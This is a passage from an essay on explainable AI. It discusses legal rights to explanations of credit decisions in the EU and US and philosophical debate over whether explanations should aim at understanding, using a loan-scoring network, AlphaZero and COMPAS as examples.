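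If the network had thirty inputs and millions of weights, the bank could still list the data and offer some counterfactuals, but it could not write such a sentence. The hard part of the ruling would be explaining "how". The bank would have to simplify, and somebody would have to judge whether the simplified account still described what the bank had done.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a separate right to explanation, set out in *Article 86* (European Commission consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk). It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. Systems listed under critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.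 They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

This right is broader than the GDPR's in one way, because it doesn't require a purely automated decision. It would apply when a loan officer at a bank looks at the score and then decides. But it also seems to require less information about the model. The bank might answer that the network scored the application below the threshold and that the officer saw no reason to override it. This answer describes the AI's role and the main elements of the decision quite clearly, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the score was low.

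The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants a more demanding reading of Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling also defines the right in that article, since both laws refer to "meaningful" explanations and both are meant to help people use their other rights. This is an interest group's position, and the wording overlaps only in part. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that the article doesn't apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

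The date when the right begins is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the text of Article 86 unchanged and kept 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. But it postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including the rules on which systems count as high-risk, to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the same two dates. An applicant could plausibly argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. The bank could reply, also plausibly, that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

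If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act covers the organisations that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and keeps the design might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have duties under the GDPR.

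### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision, whether a person or a model made it. The lender must either send the reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. Lenders can't just say that the applicant fell short of their internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

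Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, lenders that use a scoring system must give reasons based on factors the system actually scored. They can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because it would puzzle the applicant. More than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to the commentary. Lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that it was too short.

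A bank could therefore explain the loan refusal with a phrase such as "level of debt". That would hardly satisfy the Court of Justice, because the applicant wouldn't learn how the bank had used the figure. But American applicants can get their reasons without knowing any data protection law or going to court.

A short reason can also be surprisingly good. The sample form in Regulation B includes "excessive obligations in relation to income". For the loan network, this is more informative than "income +2, debt −3" because it shows that the same debt counts less against someone who earns more. An applicant who read it would have some idea why the bank approved the neighbour.

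The commentary also gives lenders some choice of comparison group, so two lenders with identical models could send the same person different main reasons, and both might comply with the rule.

### What the law can show about the aim of explanation

All these laws connect explanations with something people can do. Congress introduced the duty to give reasons so that applicants could learn where their finances fell short and correct a lender's mistakes. According to the heading of the CJEU's press release, an explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. BEUC wants explanations under the AI Act to help people recognise when a company has broken the law, so that they can complain to an authority.

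BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that what people need to see often depends on which right they want to use. Someone who can demand corrections has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors affected the decision. The loan counterfactual might help a person who wants to reapply, but it would do little for a person who suspects discrimination.

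These laws are good evidence that societies want more for their citizens than correct descriptions. They also suggest that lawmakers value understanding mainly as a means, since a person who understands a refusal but can't contest it has gained little of what the GDPR set out to protect. A judge can order a company to write intelligibly, but it takes an experiment to find out whether readers understand the result. People often misread counterfactuals, the kind of statement the Court suggested. The laws also cover only certain decisions about individuals, so they give no guidance on what a developer or a scientist should want from an explanation.

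### When the bank prefers one explanation

A bank may also have reasons of its own to prefer one true explanation to another. Suppose its network deducts one point from the score of anyone who lives in certain postcodes. An applicant in one of these earns £50,000 and owes £20,000. With those figures, the score would be 1 anywhere else, which is enough for a loan, but here it is 0 and the bank refuses. Each of these statements is true:

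- With an income of £60,000, you would have got the loan.
- With £3,400 less debt, you would have got the loan.
- With a different postcode, you would have got the loan.

The bank would probably not want to send the last one, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. It can send the other two without lying. Shapley attributions also let the bank hide the postcode's role, by choosing whom to compare the applicant with. If it chooses an approved person in the same postcode who earns £60,000 and owes £20,000, income gets −1 and the postcode gets 0. If it chooses an approved person from another postcode with the same income and debt as the applicant, the postcode gets −1 and income gets 0.

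Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation adversarial when the person who gives the explanation and the person who receives it have opposing interests. Having many possible explanations is a nuisance for a developer debugging her own model, but she has no reason to pick a misleading one, whereas a bank facing a possible complaint does. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanation methods can't provide the transparency that laws aim for, and that other mechanisms would often achieve the laws' aims better.

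This is convincing as long as the bank decides what to include. A law can limit that choice, so it is valuable that the Court requires people to be able to understand which data a company used. An honest answer would mention the postcode, whichever counterfactual the bank preferred, though the applicant still couldn't check that the list of data was complete.

An authority might be able to. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, the CJEU requires it to give that information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court also held that the GDPR doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when trade secrets were at risk. An authority that had the model could change the postcode and run it again, which would be more useful than reading the bank's explanation or the kind of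 circuit analysis that Mahale found too unstable to file. But the Court created this procedure to decide how much the applicant may see, so an authority could follow it without testing the model.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) discuss counterfactuals together with the principal reasons American lenders give, because both highlight some features of an application and leave out the rest. Even a well-meaning bank has to choose which features to highlight. They argue that such explanations are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook.

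One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant might change jobs to earn more, and a larger model might then lower their score for having just started a new job. Another assumption is that different changes can be compared using the training data alone. A particular family may find it harder to cut its debt by £3,400 than to raise its income by £10,000, whatever is typical among borrowers. Changing a feature can also affect a person's life outside the decision, since someone who pays off a debt may have no money left for an emergency.

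The explanation also assumes that the model will stay the same until the person reapplies, and that going further in the recommended direction never hurts. The second assumption would fail for Lender B, whose score fell once income passed £20,000. The explanation also assumes a yes-or-no decision, while many lenders also vary the interest rate. A bank could guard against model changes by promising to honour its counterfactual for six months, but the other assumptions concern the applicant's life as much as the model.

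That leads to what Barocas and colleagues call a paradox. Counterfactuals seem to respect people's autonomy, because they let the applicant decide what to do next. But to choose the most helpful one, the bank would have to learn a lot about the applicant's circumstances and decide for them what is realistic. Sending a long list of counterfactuals would avoid this, but it would give the applicant more to read and reveal more of the model, which the bank usually wants to keep secret.

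### Who gets explanations in practice

Most early XAI tools were not made for applicants. In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) distinguished "inside" explanations, which help developers debug and validate a network, from "outside" explanations for people without technical training. They found that existing methods for neural networks produced the inside kind. For example, a method that traces how an input led to an output doesn't show how the output could have been different. In their example of a loan refusal, the applicant would want to know which attribute held them back and what they could change, such as earning $1,000 more a month. The applicant would also need to know if the cause was something they couldn't change, such as their gender.

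*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in interviews with about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Machine learning engineers used most of the explanation methods to debug models, and few of the methods reached the people the models affected. The organisations were not a random sample, and the proportions may have changed in the six years since the interviews, now that companies can give their customers access to a language model.

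Engineers came first for good reasons. Gilpin and colleagues mention a breast cancer classifier that had learned to recognise the resolution of the scanner. An engineer who discovers this can collect better data and retrain the model. A patient who heard that resolution had influenced her result would first need someone to tell her that it shouldn't have. Engineers also have access to the model, so they can test an explanation that looks suspicious. And companies save money when an explanation helps engineers find a bug, but may be sued when one shows a customer that the model used a questionable factor.

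According to the blog post on CK's case, people in most EU countries can see from their credit reports which data credit agencies hold on them, but the agencies have refused to disclose how they weight those data. The ruling has prompted some efforts to change this. Within two weeks, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to draw attention to the ruling. The Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) wrote a manual for businesses on behalf of an Austrian ministry, with a chapter on how to respond to requests under Article 86.

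BEUC fears that without clear guidelines the right to an explanation in Article 86 will be a formality. It wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. If a company believes it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to say why within a short deadline. CK had to go to court to establish that Dun & Bradstreet had not given proper reasons for refusing to explain.

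## Whether explainable AI should aim at understanding

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK an accurate explanation as soon as she asked for one. She might have read it and been no wiser. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that XAI has the wrong aim. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is easy to have a correct explanation of what a neural network did.
2. Most correct explanations don't help the people who need them.
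3. XAI can't achieve its goals unless those people understand.
4. So correct explanations aren't enough, and XAI should aim at understanding.

### Whether the argument works

Erasmus and colleagues hold that complexity never makes a network unexplainable, so they would agree that correct explanations are easy to get. That is true for a bank that has the network's weights, but not for an applicant who doesn't, and it is less true of short explanations. Mahale's analysts, for example, had every weight of GPT-2 small and could still have filed nine different statements about it.

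The case for aiming XAI at understanding doesn't depend much on whether correct explanations are easy to get or impossible. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez argued that nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's individual decisions. He wanted XAI to aim at understanding because a person can understand something partly through statements that aren't strictly true.

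Páez had two further reasons, which don't depend on truth. Science students are supposed to become experts eventually, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist, so an explanation has to suit what those users already know. Researchers also have no clear target when they try to explain a model if they haven't decided what it means for a person to understand it.

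Showing that most correct explanations don't help people is harder, because researchers rarely check. Páez cites a survey by Keane and colleagues of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations. Only 36 of those papers included a study with users. Where researchers have checked, the results vary. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, people who saw only counterfactuals were no better than people without explanations at identifying the factor behind a system's advice or predicting its advice in new situations. People who saw rules became better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. Almost half of Baer's participants learned to predict an AI well from correct heat maps. A safer claim is that correct explanations often fail to help, and that nobody can tell whether an explanation helps without testing it on people.

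Most of the disagreement is about whether XAI's goals require people to understand AI. Even if they do, understanding might only be a means to those goals. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, say that it usually is, and that people want to understand AI for the sake of things like fairness, accountability and human oversight. This leaves the more modest conclusion that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it helps people understand, as well as whether it is correct. To do that, they need to know what understanding is.

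### Understanding as something people can do

De Regt gives the example of a student who is asked why global warming happens and correctly answers, "because of the increase of CO2". The student may know this cause without understanding how it leads to warming. To understand that, she would need some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. A loan applicant who knows only that their debt was too high is in a similar position.

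Philosophers often say that the student hasn't "grasped" the connection. Páez replaces this metaphor with success in using what one knows. He follows Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that someone who understands a thing can say what would have happened if circumstances had been different, what would happen if something changed, and how to bring about a result they want. Páez adds that people also show understanding when they repair a system, improve it, profit from it or game it. An applicant who moved a debt into a spouse's name for a week would understand something about how the bank decides.

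On this view, watching what people do is enough to tell whether they understand. But what counts as success depends on the context. De Regt points out that seventeenth-century scientists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, while eighteenth-century scientists, after Newton, took action at a distance as the model of intelligibility. If standards can vary this much, a bank might set a very low one for its customers' understanding, so it matters who decides which abilities count.

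Speith and colleagues make the choice more explicit by listing six groups of abilities drawn from philosophy, psychology, education and AI research. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the loan network illustrates the abilities too.

| Ability | What it would mean for the loan network |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing that a score of −1 means a refusal |
| Assessing | Noticing that a deduction for living in a certain postcode may be unfair |
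| Predicting | Expecting the bank to approve the neighbour |
| Intervening | Finding a change that would get the loan, or removing the postcode from the model |
| Explaining | Saying that each pound of debt above £10,000 cancels out three pounds of income |
| Designing | Choosing formulas that meet the bank's requirements and knowing how they work |

The later abilities tend to be harder, but people don't have to acquire them in this order. A programmer could explain exactly how a hiring system ranks people without knowing enough about hiring to assess whether a ranking is appropriate. Not everyone should aim for the hardest ability. In Speith and colleagues' example, a rejected job applicant called April wants to know whether the system treated her unfairly, so she has to assess whether a protected attribute such as her gender influenced the result. An auditor also has to predict whether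 the system will stay fair, and a developer has to intervene if it isn't.

One objection to the abilities account is that a person can perform well without understanding, for example by repeating an explanation by rote or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues reply that this is a reason to test people properly, by asking them to put the explanation in their own words or to predict a range of different cases. In Baer's experiment, some people who predicted the AI well named the wrong rule, so one test isn't enough. On the abilities account, these people could predict but not explain. Speith and colleagues allow that understanding may involve more than abilities, and claim only that abilities are the most useful way for XAI researchers to think about it.

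*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defines the field's terms by reference to understanding. A model is transparent or interpretable to a person if that person can understand it well enough. It is explainable to them if it comes with an explanation that enables them to understand why it made its decision. Fleisher holds that accepting the explanation and being able to use its causal information is enough for understanding, though there may be other ways to understand.

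By this definition, a list of 11 million weights wouldn't make the mammogram network explainable to a patient. Erasmus and colleagues would say the network was explainable all along, so their disagreement with Fleisher is partly about what "explainable" means. Fleisher's definition has a practical advantage, though, because a bank can be responsible for putting applicants "in a position to understand." It can write a letter that applicants would be able to use if they read it, even though it can't make them read it.

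### Whether a false model can help people understand

An explanation short enough for most people to use will often misdescribe the network. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether people can understand something through a false description.

Catherine Elgin thinks they can, and her usual example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law treats the gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law is close enough to the truth under many conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. Elgin calls such models "true enough", and philosophers call the deliberate inaccuracies in them idealizations.

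Angela Potochnik defends idealizations that are much further from the truth. Vampire bats need to feed every night, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. To explain how this could evolve, biologists model the bats as players in a repeated game, in which those who return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. According to Potochnik, these false assumptions help people understand because they remove complications that would hide the benefit of returning favours.

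Fleisher uses these examples to defend LIME, which explains a prediction with a simple weighted sum. Critics object that the weighted sum doesn't work the way the network does and sometimes gives different answers. Babic and colleagues call what people get from such methods "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that the sum differs from the network in both ways but denies that this prevents people from understanding, since the gas law differs from real gases in the same ways.

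He compares LIME with scientific models in three respects. Both are simple enough for a person to work with. Both mark some factors as unimportant, the gas law by ignoring the attraction between molecules and LIME by greying out parts of an image. Both also focus on the causes that interest people. LIME does this by considering only small changes to the input, which are more useful to a loan applicant than enormous ones.

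In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) explains why a simplified model's unavoidable errors matter. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and people who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't rely on it for any of them.

Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about what the model uses. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. An explanation such as "the system predicts you will be arrested because you are black" could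 therefore fit the predictions well and still be false.

The comparison with the gas law also fails in one respect, because physicists know roughly when the law fails and that real molecules attract each other. Marking a factor as unimportant by setting it to zero works because competent readers recognise that the zero is deliberate. An applicant who gets a LIME chart with no bar for income would probably think that income didn't matter. The close-range loan formula would also mislead a reader who didn't know that it fails for applicants with little debt.

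A false model can help people understand if it is accurate about what they want to know and they know where it stops applying. For example, a weighted sum can misdescribe how a network calculates its result but still correctly show what would change that result. ProPublica's model may have been wrong about what its readers cared about. Fleisher sets a stricter standard when a bank has to justify a decision to the person it affects. If the bank says that the applicant's income was too low, that must be what drove the decision, however helpful another explanation might be. He also admits that current methods often give conflicting explanations, and defends them only against the claim that they could never produce genuine understanding.

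### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Páez mentions examples as another way to reach understanding, even without an explanation. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tried this with AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess only by playing against itself. It plays better than any human, so the researchers wanted to know whether top players could learn something from it.

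They searched the network's internal activity for patterns connected with its plans and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept the concepts that contained information from AlphaZero's games that was missing from human games. They also checked that another AI system with no prior knowledge of a concept could learn and use it. For each remaining concept, they found chess positions that illustrated it well.

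Four grandmasters first chose moves in several such positions. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, without any explanation in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of positions.

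| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters rose from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only one position. The new positions may have been easier, and no group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

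The grandmasters' comments are more informative than their scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. After seeing this, the grandmaster wrote that the detour was clever because the advanced pawn spoiled one of Black's plans and gave White a target to attack. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four positions for this concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

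This matters for a dispute about whether people can understand something without an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues say they can't, and the philosophers Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa hold similar views about science. AlphaZero gave the grandmaster no reasons, so people can come to understand without being given an explanation. But the grandmaster then worked out the reasons and wrote them down, which is a way of having an explanation. The experiment therefore supports teaching people with examples, but it doesn't refute Erasmus and colleagues.

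Chess is also a favourable case because grandmasters, who may know nothing about neural networks, have spent their lives working out why chess moves are good. A refused applicant who looked through twelve other people's applications would have much less relevant knowledge. The applicant might still learn more from those applications than from "income +2, debt −3", and a bank could test this with invented applicants.

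### Simpler models and tested models

Rudin would rather avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or debt, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. For example, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. But a company can't easily charge for three short rules, so Rudin expects that switching to simple models will require new policy.

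One of Páez's examples supports her case. To show how a simplified model can help people understand, he uses short lists of if-then rules that Letham, Rudin and colleagues developed to predict strokes. The lists predicted strokes about as well as one more complex kind of model and not much worse than two others. If a list of rules is nearly as accurate as an opaque model, a hospital may as well use the list instead of the model.

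For loans, replacing an opaque network with a simple model seems right unless the bank can show that its network is clearly better. For recognising images or translating text, simple models are not a serious alternative. Using a simple model is still a way of helping people understand, so a bank would have to test whether applicants understood it. Even a formula with eight terms seemed to confuse people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments.

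Other critics think that people can rely on a system without understanding it. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that medicine often works this way, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about acetaminophen (paracetamol), which trials have shown to be safe and effective even though nobody fully understands how it works. They want experts in each field to test and certify AI systems and check their outputs. Other people would then rely on the experts, as patients rely on pharmacists. Developers could keep studying how models work, but companies would stop offering the public unfaithful explanations.

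There is evidence that explanations can mislead even professionals. In one study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. When a biased AI system gave them predictions with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. In another study, people trusted an AI about as much when its explanations contained no useful information as when they were genuine.

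Afroogh and colleagues also offer a logical argument. If a simplified model matches the original completely, the original needed no explanation. If it doesn't, explaining the difference requires another model, which requires another to explain it, and so on forever. This isn't convincing, because one can often just say where a simplified model fails. The close-range loan formula, for example, needs only a note of which incomes and debts it covers.

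Their practical proposal is better, but it works best where experts can check the answers. A radiologist can compare her own judgement of a mammogram with the network's grade. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Afroogh and colleagues also concentrate on one purpose of XAI, helping users trust AI systems to the right degree. They write that a system that was always accurate would need no explanation. But a bank could predict defaults perfectly from people's postcodes and still owe them an explanation of why it used postcodes.

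Maya Krishnan, whose view Speith and colleagues discuss, objects more generally that words like "explainability" and "understanding" cause more trouble than they are worth, and that researchers should work directly on what people want, such as fairness. For example, an auditor who suspects a bank of using postcodes can change the postcode and run the model again without first settling what understanding is.

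Speith and colleagues reply that many different goals run into the same difficulties, which are easier to solve together. They add that researchers need some independent idea of understanding to say how explanations could help with any of these goals. They also distinguish a system that is fair from one that people know to be fair. A hiring system could treat everyone fairly without anybody understanding it, but April would have no way of knowing whether it had treated her fairly. Krishnan could answer that April can know this by trusting an auditor, though whether that is good enough depends on what April wants to do.

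### Five things people want from explanations

One can test the claim that XAI's goals require understanding by considering each goal separately. In the table, "explanation" means the person receives a correct explanation, and "understanding" means they have the abilities needed for the goal.

| Goal | Explanation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Neither necessary nor sufficient | Usually necessary to repair an error, but not to notice it |
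| Justified trust | Neither necessary nor sufficient | Not necessary for users if others have tested the system well |
| Contesting a decision | Necessary for some objections, but not sufficient | Necessary for whoever argues the case, but not sufficient |
| Changing the outcome | Sometimes sufficient | Not necessary if nothing else changes |
| Accountability | Necessary for giving reasons, but not sufficient | Necessary for giving reasons, but not sufficient |

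People can often notice an error without knowing anything about the network, as when an image classifier labels a person as a gorilla. To repair the classifier, a developer usually has to find the cause. An explanation can suggest one, as when LIME showed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But Rudin points out that if the explanation is unreliable, the developer has two models to debug instead of one. The developer therefore has to be able to test the suggested cause, for example by checking whether the classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf, and this ability matters more than having the explanation.

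Good test results can be enough for trust, as with paracetamol. But a test only justifies trust in similar conditions. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis that had learned to detect how the hospital's staff worked instead of signs of the disease. Such a model might pass every test in one hospital and fail in another with different routines. To foresee this, somebody has to know what the model relies on, though not necessarily the patient or even the doctor. Understanding a model isn't sufficient for trust, since someone who understands a bad model should distrust it. Páez notes that trust also depends on what people stand to lose, so two people with the same information about a model may reasonably make different decisions.

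A person can sometimes contest a decision while understanding little about the model behind it. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debt as £20,000 instead of £2,000, the applicant only has to see the figure. To object that the bank used their postcode, they need a true statement that it did, and they have to recognise why this might be unfair. They could also rely on a lawyer or consumer organisation to understand the case for them. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A defendant's lawyer could use that fact without understanding anything else about COMPAS. But understanding will not help if nobody has the power to reverse the decision, which is why it matters that the Court of Justice connected CK's right to an explanation with her right to contest the result.

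Wachter and colleagues have the best case when people want to change an outcome. Páez quotes their view that explanations should be "a means to help a data-subject act rather than merely understand". The refused applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, can pay off £6,700 and get the loan without knowing why this works. Páez objects that people learn from the counterfactual how to change the result but not why it changes. That is true, but an applicant who gets the loan may not care why the result changed.

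His other objection is more serious. Counterfactuals usually assume that one feature can change while the rest stay the same, and Karimi and colleagues argue that people need to know how the features affect each other. Suppose the applicant pays off the £6,700 by selling the van they use for work, and their income falls to £25,000. Their score is then 0.5, and the bank refuses again. The counterfactual was correct, but it assumed that their income would stay the same. If they had understood the rule, they could have worked out in advance that on £25,000 they would have to reduce their debt to about £11,600. Understanding is not sufficient either, because an applicant can know exactly what the bank requires and be unable to provide it.

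Accountability depends on understanding more than the other goals do. In Speith and colleagues' example, a manager uses the hiring system's ranking to decide whom to interview. If April asks why she wasn't invited, the manager has to be able to explain the decision and justify its criteria. If the manager replied only that experts had certified the system, April would learn that its rankings are usually good, but not why it ranked her low. Fleisher holds that people in her position should get the real reasons for the decision in a form they can understand, so both a true explanation and understanding are necessary. They aren't sufficient, because the manager could explain everything perfectly and still face no consequences for a bad decision.

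A law could instead make companies pay for harmful decisions, whether or not anybody understood them. That would give companies a reason to test their systems more carefully. April might get some money, but she still wouldn't know why the company had turned her down.
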